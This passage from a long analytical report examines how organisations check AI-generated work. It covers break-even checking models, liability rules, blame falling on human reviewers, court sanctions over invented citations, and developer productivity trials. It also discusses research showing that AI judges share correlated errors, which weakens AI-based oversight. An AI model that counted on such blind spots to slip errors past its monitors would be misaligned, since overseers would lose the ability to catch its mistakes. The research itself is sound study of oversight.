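| 100 tasks, slow checks (v = 0.9) that catch 90% | 102.1 | 1.0 |
| 200 tasks, quick checks that catch 90% | 120.2 | 2.0 |

Quick checks that catch 90% of the errors greatly reduce labour and leave risk unchanged, which is the pattern the common account attributes to past automation. The firm still saves labour with a lower catch rate but takes on 60% more risk, while slow checks keep risk constant but save no labour. Doubling the output leaves time and risk per task as they were in the third row but raises both totals above their starting point. To double output without increasing the total number of uncaught errors, checkers would have to catch over 98% of the AI's errors.

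Risk per task does not rise if e × (1 − c) is no higher than q, so checkers have to catch at least 1 − q/e of the errors. That means catching 90% of the errors if the AI errs in 10% of tasks, and half if it errs in 2%. If the AI errs no more often than people do, the firm could stop checking without raising the error rate. Checkers can therefore miss a larger share of errors when the AI is better, but better AI may also make them worse at catching errors. The paper cites work by Bastani and Cachon, who found that keeping people vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer.

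The catch rate also depends on how long people spend checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose how thoroughly to check, with each further step costing more than the last. Obvious errors are easy to find, while deeper checks may mean recomputing a result, comparing it with outside sources or asking an expert. On one of the paper's example cost curves, the last tenth of the possible effort costs nearly twice as much as the first. If catching 90% of the errors instead of 80% took twice the checking time, human time in the table would be 72.1, still well below 100.

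### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

The break-even model treats v as fixed. Catalini and colleagues ask how the cost of checking will change relative to the cost of producing the work. In their model, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as these grow. The cost to verify the result is

wage × time until the outcome is known / experience of the checker

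A compiler may detect an error in milliseconds, while the outcome of a venture capital investment may not be known for years. The person who approved the investment remains exposed to a mistake throughout, so verification can be very burdensome even if reading the proposal takes an hour. An experienced checker can foresee more of the outcome, which reduces the burden.

A firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a person's wage. It can verify the result when doing so costs less than the most it is willing to spend on checking. Together, these two conditions give four regimes:

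| | Verification is affordable | Verification is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **A person is cheaper than a machine** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Tasks in the left column become safe to automate, while those in the right column become cheap to automate when checking the results is still too expensive. Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why people first adopted generative AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds.

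The model does not estimate how many tasks belong in each regime. The gap between the two costs widens because the model assumes computing power grows quickly and human experience does not. Testing this would require measuring checking times for comparable tasks over several years.

### Why a firm may stop checking

A firm may skip a check that would be worthwhile for society. Suppose an output has a 10% chance of containing an error that does $100 of harm. A check that catches 80% of such errors prevents $8 of harm on average, so it is worth doing if it costs $2. But if the firm bears only a fifth of the harm, and customers or other people bear the rest, the $2 check saves the firm only $1.60, so the firm is better off using the output unchecked.

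Catalini and colleagues call unverified use privately rational in this sense. In their model, a firm's spending on verification falls towards the minimum as its liability approaches zero. When the firm bears the harm, deploying more AI increases its exposure and gives it more reason to check. Their prediction of widespread unverified use therefore depends at least as much on weak liability as on the technology.

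Competition can make the problem worse. If buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, a careful supplier has higher costs but cannot charge more. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) models a similar failure among those who evaluate work. When checking costs more than its expected benefit, evaluators stop trying to distinguish cheap generated output from work based on years of learning. They then pay the same for both, and the people who invested in learning leave the market. As the share of skilled work falls, other evaluators also have less reason to look for it.

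Catalini, interviewed by Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, compares unverified output to technical debt, meaning software shortcuts that somebody has to repair later. Catalini cites the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. The paper adds the failure of Zillow's home-buying business in 2021, after an algorithm had overvalued houses. These cases support the claim that unverified automation can hide losses, but both involved older algorithms, so they are weak evidence that generative AI breaks the historical pattern.

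### The loss of junior training

Bainbridge reported a worry that future supervisors would never have run a plant by hand. Catalini and colleagues give this worry a formal version, the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, experience in the long run equals

(practice on real work + simulated practice) / rate at which experience fades

If AI takes over half of the real work and nothing replaces the lost practice, experience eventually falls by half. At a given wage, the cost to verify then doubles. For the firm in the break-even example, v would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and human time from 0.61 to 0.73. The firm would still keep more than two-thirds of its saving from AI. But less experienced checkers may also miss more errors, which would raise the expected loss.

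In an extension of the model, if pay rises faster than experience, a more experienced checker is quicker but still costs more per check. Losing experience would then make each check cheaper, the reverse of the simple model's result. Which version fits a profession depends on how steeply pay rises with skill.

Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* cites another study, in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters and kept about as many senior staff. Both findings are consistent with a missing junior loop, but they measure employment rather than the supply of competent reviewers, and any effect on that supply would take years to appear.

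Senior experts may also help to replace themselves, because their corrections to an AI system's output can become training data for the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". They suggest simulated practice as a substitute for junior work, much as Bainbridge recommended simulators for plant operators.

### Liability as a limit on replacement

Other models predict that firms which bear the cost of errors will keep people in risky jobs. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, compare people and AI by the sum

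direct cost + λ × risk

where λ is the weight that the organisation gives to risk. The firm replaces a person only if the sum is lower for the AI. For AI, risk includes unreliable output, legal and regulatory exposure, and damage to the firm's reputation. If a person costs $50 an hour and an AI $20, but the weighted risks are $5 and $40, the totals are $55 and $60 and the person keeps the job.

Banerjee and Singh argue that highly skilled workers can be the first it is profitable to replace, unless the risk of using AI in their jobs is large enough to offset their higher pay. This result depends on the assumption that the cost of AI rises no faster with capability than human pay rises with skill. They do not test that assumption against data from firms.

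Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, applied a similar idea to 923 American occupations. They divided the work into 2,087 activities and had four language models score each activity on how well AI could do it and how much harm a failure might cause. They used these scores to calculate an automation index between 0 and 1. They capped the index at 0.3 if a failure risked serious litigation and set it to zero if a failure risked injury or death, however capable the AI was.

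Each task received the score of its lowest-scoring activity, on the principle that one unacceptable step keeps a person involved in the whole task. If AI could safely do four of a task's five steps but the fifth might injure someone, the task scored zero, even though the average would be 0.8. Only 41 occupations, or 4.4%, were rated highly exposed to automation. Data scientists scored highest at 0.71, just ahead of editors. Oral surgeons and dishwashers both scored zero, so the index also reflects how badly language models do physical work.

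Gao and Huang built the effect of liability into their formula, so the index cannot show how strong that effect is. They call the caps heuristic. Loosening or tightening the caps changed the scores but hardly changed the ranking of occupations. The four models that supplied the scores date from 2024, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, so the scores reflect an outdated estimate of what AI can do.

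Gao and Huang got more direct evidence by comparing the scores with the judgement of 31 experts, who rated 100 of the activities. Where the four models disagreed most about the risk, they gave an average rating of 2.51 on a five-point scale, while experts in risk and management gave 2.86. People who work with liability may therefore be slower to automate than a purely technical assessment suggests.

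These models are compatible with Catalini and colleagues' model, which also expects firms to pay for expert checking in fields such as health care and finance, where failures are expensive for the firm. Banerjee and Singh assume that the organisation takes the risk into account when it decides, while Catalini and colleagues add the case in which somebody else pays for the failure. Liability rules therefore affect both how many people organisations keep and how much those people check.

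### Capping output at what people can review

One proposal would limit the amount of AI work to what people can properly check. Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, writes the rule as

V_eff = min(V, C_max)

where V is the amount the AI could produce, C_max the amount people can review and V_eff the amount allowed. In practice, each reviewer would have a daily limit on cases and could not approve several at once. Reviewers would also have to switch between kinds of task, because Naito expects people who read a lot of AI output to start treating its habits as normal and stop noticing what is wrong. If that happens, p rises with volume even though the AI itself has not become worse.

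Naito's main example is an agency that reviews 1,000 drug applications a year and wrongly approves a harmful drug in 0.1% of cases, or one a year. If AI increases the number of applications to 100,000 and reduces the error rate to 0.01%, the agency approves ten harmful drugs a year, even though each decision is more reliable. These figures are hypothetical, but Naito reports that patent filings in Japan reached about 82,000 in December 2025, roughly 2.7 times November's total, after applicants adopted AI drafting tools.

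Naito also argues that because the chance of an error can never reach zero, expected loss must grow without limit as volume grows. That does not follow, because expected loss stays level if the chance of an error falls as fast as volume rises. For decades, the accident rate of airliners fell even faster than the number of flights rose. Naito's conclusion holds only if error rates fall more slowly than output grows. The drug example also leaves out the benefits. A hundred times as many applications could include many useful drugs, and a cap would delay those too.

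In the example of the clerks, a cap would limit the four supervisors to the 960 cases a day they can properly review, which would preserve nearly all of the original saving. The cap would stop higher volume from weakening the checks, but the firm could then grow only by hiring, as it must whenever every case is reviewed.

Catalini and colleagues propose a more flexible limit, based on a maximum acceptable amount of risk. The permitted amount of AI work is that maximum divided by the product of the unverified share of the work and the degree to which the system departs from what people intended. If a firm raises the verified share from 80% to 90%, the unverified share halves and the firm may deploy twice as much AI. Better checking therefore raises the limit, whereas Naito regards reviewing capacity as a biological limit that tools cannot change much. The formula is hard to apply because the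 firm would have to measure how far its system departs from people's intentions, including in work that nobody has checked.

### How checking gets cheaper

The argument against all these warnings is that checking can get easier too. Naito exempts mathematical proofs and some computer programs from the cap, because a machine can check whether they are correct. Catalini and colleagues likewise describe "easy verification", in which people can safely use an answer without understanding how the AI found it.

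Lean, a proof checker, is the clearest example. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and Lean checks whether every step follows logically. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant, but it may be a few lines long even when the proof runs to thousands. In the break-even formula, v is then close to zero and c is close to 100%.

The AI's error rate also matters much less, because the AI can try again whenever the checker rejects its work. A system that fails nine times in ten needs ten attempts on average, but none of the failures takes up a person's time. A very unreliable system with a mechanical checker can therefore save more human time than a fairly reliable system without one.

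Tests do something similar for ordinary software, but only for the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a program that passes every functional test but has a security weakness deep in the code it relies on. Where tests cover nearly everything that matters, code is almost as easy to check as a proof. Elsewhere, tests catch the obvious errors, but people still have to find the obscure ones.

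Sampling is useful when no mechanical test exists. A firm that wants to show an error rate below 1% needs the same sample of about 300 outputs whether it produced 10,000 or a million. If each check takes 0.2 units of time, the sample takes 60 units, which is 0.006 per output for 10,000 outputs and 0.00006 for a million. Supervision time per output therefore falls as volume grows, which cannot happen under full review. Catalini and colleagues consider sampling inevitable as AI output increases, although it leaves errors in the outputs that nobody checks.

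Better-organised output also takes less time to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) breaks the checking of a scientific paper into steps, including finding the main claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions and testing whether the evidence supports the claims. An author who sets out the claims, evidence and assumptions saves every reader from having to reconstruct them. If this takes the author an hour and saves each reader ten minutes, six readers together save as much time as the author spent. An AI could set them out very cheaply, but readers would still have to check that the evidence supports the claims.

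AI reviewers could reduce human checking further, but they can cost more than the system that wrote the output. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), language models wrote misinformation articles and an AI agent checked the facts. Checking cost several times as much as writing, mainly because the agent had to search the web at 2.5 cents a search. This supports the view that verification is harder than generation, even for machines. But the paper reports both costs in US cents per article, so a machine check could still be far cheaper than a human one.

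### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A cheap AI reviewer is valuable only if it notices what the first system got wrong. Suppose a writing system errs in 10% of its outputs and a reviewing system misses 20% of the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 2% of outputs. If a second reviewer is equally good and its misses are independent of the first one's, only 4% of the errors pass both, which leaves 0.4%. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the second adds less. With m as the miss rate and ρ as the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss an error is

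m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

A ρ of 0.21 raises the chance that both reviewers miss an error from 4% to about 7.4%, so uncaught errors remain in 0.74% of outputs. That is nearly twice the rate for two independent reviewers, but still much lower than the rate for one reviewer alone. The firm in the break-even example kept its risk constant by catching 90% of errors, and the pair catches less than that if ρ is above about 0.38.

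The figure of 0.21 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a study of how language models judge the work of others. It was the average correlation between the errors of ten AI judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), gives the same result and implies that even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only if the researchers ignored the shared errors.

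Choosing better models, or models from different companies, still leaves the risk that they make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate, or if they shared a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. Hard questions did not seem to be the main reason, since similarity was only slightly higher on them.

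Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared both kinds of AI judge with human raters. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by Jev, a decision model, even at higher effort. The models might have had similar training, or the raters might have followed unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves. The data could not separate these explanations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* adds that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so good models may choose the same near miss.

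Catalini and colleagues assume that AI checking greatly increases the rate at which systems drift from human intentions, but they do not estimate the increase. The measured correlations are more moderate, which supports using AI reviewers to remove errors but not treating their agreement as proof that an output is correct. Lean, like Cabot Bank's deposit slips, avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules of logic and was not trained on the same data as the writer.

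Where no independent check of this kind exists, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the AI judges are and which mistakes they share. The set doesn't have to grow with the volume of work, so it adds little supervision per case. But someone has to know the right answers, and a firm that changes either the writer or the reviewer has to test the new combination.

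## Who is held responsible for AI-produced work

A firm that cannot afford to have people check every output can still require them to sign off on each one. If an approval takes five seconds, the four supervisors in the clerk example can together approve 5,000 cases in under two hours, far more than they could properly check in a day. Each supervisor is then responsible for five times as much expected loss as at 1,000 cases while doing less work than before, and a time sheet would record only the lighter workload.

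Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a similar incident in a New York lawsuit. A lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief with his typed signature still contained a chatbot's introduction to its own edits, "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The court fined the lawyer and his client jointly and referred the lawyer to its grievance committee.

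### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

People are causally responsible for a harm if their actions or omissions helped bring it about. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, which usually requires that they could have known what was happening and could have acted differently. Legal responsibility, or liability, depends on tests that the law sets. For example, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in malpractice cases, American and German courts both ask whether the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury.

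When an AI system drafts a decision that wrongly refuses someone a benefit and an official approves it, causal responsibility extends beyond the official to the developer who trained the system, the agency that bought it and the manager who set the daily quota. Moral responsibility depends on what each of them knew and controlled. An official who had an hour for the file deserves blame for missing an obvious mistake, but much of the blame belongs to the manager if the official had only 23 seconds. Legal responsibility shifts only through a statute, a court ruling or a contract, so it may stay with the official even when the official no longer has much control over the result.

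Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American rules for AI in government may produce this situation. The rules often require a human reviewer but don't require that the reviewer be in a position to judge. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. Industry panellists told Victoria University of Wellington that reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they cannot keep up. These reviewers face Woods's double bind because they are responsible for decisions over which they have little real authority.

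### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation for working properly.

One of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The software misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received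 three years' probation.

Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the boredom of watching a car drive itself. Several parties had helped to cause the death, but only the driver got a criminal record. Uber reached a financial settlement with the victim's family.

Elish's account of aviation shows how rules can place blame on the human operator. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has by definition worked correctly, so only the pilot can have failed. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have upheld this. The terms of use for many AI products may have a similar effect. They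 include instructions to check the output, so any error that gets through looks like the user's failure to check.

Some accidents do not produce a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. Blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because investigators had found the software fault before the accidents became widely known. The technicians also could not see the malfunction. A reviewer who misses a fluent, plausible falsehood in AI output is in a similar position, but may get less sympathy because finding such errors is their job.

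Elish chose a few famous accidents and examined how officials and newspapers described them. These cases show how an operator can come to be blamed, but not how often this happens.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might assign blame in an experiment published in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 ordinary adults read about a radiologist whom a patient's side was suing for missing an abnormality. One case concerned a brain bleed and the other an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, while the other four varied whether an AI system had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate. The results for the brain bleed included these:

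| What participants read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had been right, almost 20 percentage points more participants found against the radiologist than when there was no AI. Some extra blame is reasonable, because the AI's warning gave the radiologist another chance to find the bleed. But jurors hear about a warning only after a radiologist has wrongly rejected it. Suppose 5 scans in 100 show a bleed, and an AI flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. It raises 4.5 correct flags and 9.5 false ones, so a radiologist should reject about two-thirds of them. Those correct rejections don't lead to lawsuits,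 which may be why error rates helped the defence. Bernstein says people sympathise more with radiologists who contradict an AI once they know it makes mistakes.

The same team then studied how the order of work affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI's opinion. The extra reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist still missed the bleed. It would also take as long as reading a scan without AI, so a hospital that adopted this workflow for legal protection would give up the time that AI might have saved.

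Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says that radiologists now have a reason to agree with AI, because if they contradict it and are wrong, that will be used against them. Patients then go through unnecessary scans and worry.

Tacconelli and colleagues found a similar incentive in decisions about treatment. They described a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and an AI that had recommended one dose or the other. They asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. Americans rated the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had advised against it. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's support therefore raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose.

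German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the physicians' views matter more there. The physicians, too, thought it more reasonable to accept an AI's advice to give standard care (6.03) than to reject it (5.31), so expertise does not seem to stop people from judging a doctor who contradicts an AI as less reasonable.

Participants in these experiments judged short written cases, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Few real verdicts are available for comparison, because most malpractice claims end in private settlements.

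### Lawyers' duty to check

The legal profession has the clearest rules on who is responsible for AI-generated text. The American Bar Association's July 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI requires lawyers to verify the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task (LawNext, *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI*, 2024). Whatever level of review they choose, they remain "fully responsible for the work on behalf of the client" (quoted in Ezel, *What do the ethics rules require of a lawyer*).

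Courts have since set stricter rules for filings:

- In Florida, since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing declares that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) notes that this includes people who represent themselves. Courts can respond to a false declaration by dismissing the case.
- Connecticut's judges require filers to verify independently all citations and evidence that generative AI produces, and also threaten sanctions that end the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.
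- The Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to require human review of every filing that uses AI, as Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reported in November.

These rules set a minimum on the time lawyers must spend checking. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case, *Flycatcher*, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The judge held that submitting cases without reading them would have broken the rules even if his explanation were true. She did not object to his use of AI. A lawyer who drafts with AI still has to read the cases that a lawyer drafting by hand would have read during the research. AI can therefore save time on finding cases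 and writing the brief, but not on reading the cases it cites.

Penalties vary widely. A Louisiana lawyer's clerk found invented quotations in a draft written with the chatbot Claude. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The fine equals less than two hours' work at the $575 hourly rate that the *Flycatcher* court accepted for the opposing lawyer.

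The *Flycatcher* lawyer kept filing invented citations after warnings. The court ordered him to pay $38,877.59 and entered judgment against his client, who lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. In November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases in a federal lawsuit and been dishonest about them. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), she had also neglected other clients, so the suspension was not for the citations alone. The judge in the federal lawsuit declined to hold her client in contempt.

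Courts sometimes consider how much control a person had. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, was in the position of a moral crumple zone, because he had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

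### How many invented citations courts have found

The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026 (Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The cases come from dozens of countries, though coverage is best in the United States. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

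The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in about the first seven weeks of the fourth. The latest figure may rise as more decisions become known. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem overall.

These counts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not try to track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. It may also miss subtle errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misdescribed cases are harder to detect than invented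 ones, because someone has to read the case rather than just search for it.

About 60% of the American cases in that analysis involved people without a lawyer. They have no professional licence to lose and often lack the training to judge what a chatbot has written.

In litigation, the other side also gains by finding mistakes. Most office work lacks this check, and nobody has a comparable incentive to look for errors in an internal report. In *Flycatcher*, the court made the person who had not checked the citations pay the opposing lawyer who had uncovered the false ones, which gave others a reason to check.

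### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its duties mainly on organisations. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

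An employer that gives a reviewer 23 seconds per case would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support. But the Act requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, so having a person review only the exceptions can be enough. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

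The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In 2026 Parliament and the Council backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Most everyday uses of generative AI, such as drafting letters or summarising reports, are not high-risk, so these duties will not apply to them.

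### Risks to the organisation and to the worker

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using AI agents: automation, where the agent does a task without the worker, and augmentation, where it assists the worker. The paper concludes that automation concentrates risk in the organisation, mainly as operational failures and financial losses, while augmentation concentrates it in the worker, mainly as lost skills and stress.

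These risks are scenarios written by a language model. La Malfa and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, descriptions of 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. They asked for up to five risks per task, each labelled by severity and as automation or augmentation, and obtained 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers from ten occupations each rated ten scenarios about their own job, giving them an average plausibility score of 4.03 out of 5.

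The paper's percentages imply the following approximate numbers:

| | Risks to the organisation | Risks to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation** | 1,670 scenarios | 490 scenarios |
| **Augmentation** | 370 scenarios | 2,180 scenarios |

Most of the bottom-right cell is what the paper calls capability erosion. In its most common form, workers stop questioning or checking the agent's output. Agent errors are a separate category and the largest, with 2,558 scenarios. Of these, 69.5% arose under augmentation, where a person was present and could act on the wrong output.

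Part of the pattern follows from the definitions. A worker with no part in a task cannot lose the habit of checking it, so that risk almost has to appear under augmentation. The general conclusion also has exceptions. Most of the scenarios about physical harm and nearly all of those about job losses involved automation, yet harmed people.

La Malfa and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often these risks occur in real workplaces. Court records suggest that the mix may be quite different. Fabrication accounted for only 0.7% of the scenarios, but invented cases made up more than half of the errors found in legal filings. Invented cases are also among the easiest errors to detect. The study is more useful as a list of things that could go wrong than as a measure of their frequency. In particular, a firm that keeps a person involved may protect itself from sudden losses while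 that person gradually becomes a worse reviewer. The firm could then still blame the reviewer for an error that its own workflow had made likely.

### Moving liability to deployers, vendors and insurers

The reviewer need not carry the liability. An organisation that deploys AI decides how much time reviewers get, and can usually pay more compensation than they can. A vendor knows the system best and can correct a fault for every customer at once. On this view, the law should make these parties pay because they can do the most to prevent the harm. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* argues for sharing liability among clinicians, developers, manufacturers and healthcare organisations. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

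Courts have been fairly willing to hold organisations that deploy AI liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and no employee was held responsible for the mistake. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000 after a report prepared partly with generative AI turned out to contain invented references.

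Cases against vendors have made less progress. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* observed in 2020 that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable. These systems are opaque, so it is hard to prove that a particular fault caused an injury. In 2024, however, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. The judge accepted that a vendor could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had handed over part of its hiring decisions to the vendor's software.

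European law is moving further in this direction. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes two EU plans to revise liability rules, one for AI and one for defective products. The Commission withdrew the AI plan in 2025, but member states must apply the product liability directive from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either too hard to prove. The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses, so someone who loses money because of a badly drafted contract would need another basis for a claim.

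Contracts tend to shift liability back towards the customer. In their standard terms, AI providers commonly disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of outputs and cap the compensation they will pay, often at around a year's fees. Some providers, including Microsoft, promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over generated material, but that promise does not cover errors in the output.

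Insurance spreads losses but does not necessarily make them less likely. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from an AI error. If the errors are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than twenty. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion and would need far more capital to cover it.

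Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London, however, have begun to sell cover specifically for losses from AI tools that perform badly. These insurers can reduce the risk by requiring sample checks or charging careless firms more, much as courts can by fining such firms.

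Workers cannot transfer some consequences to an insurer or vendor. An insurer might reimburse a client for a lost case, but a lawyer must still serve a suspension, and a driver must still serve probation. If individuals continue to face such penalties, they may demand higher pay for signing off on work, which fits Gao and Huang's hypothesis that wages will increasingly depend on a worker's capacity to absorb risk.

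## Evidence from software development

Programmers checked each other's work long before generative AI. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, which shows colleagues the lines of the program that would differ. Reviewers comment or ask for corrections, and once they approve it, someone merges the change into the shared code. The systems they use record when each step happened.

Different people usually write and review a change, so a tool can save the author time but make the review take longer. A complete study would measure the author's time, the reviewer's time and the errors that reach users. The main studies each cover one or two of these.

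### Two trials that timed developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the research organisation METR with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

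In one trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

Checking AI output explains only part of the slowdown. Screen recordings showed that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up this output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, review and cleanup took about 11 minutes, and the task would still have taken 108 without them. The developers also spent time writing requests and waiting for answers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they may have needed less help than most programmers would.

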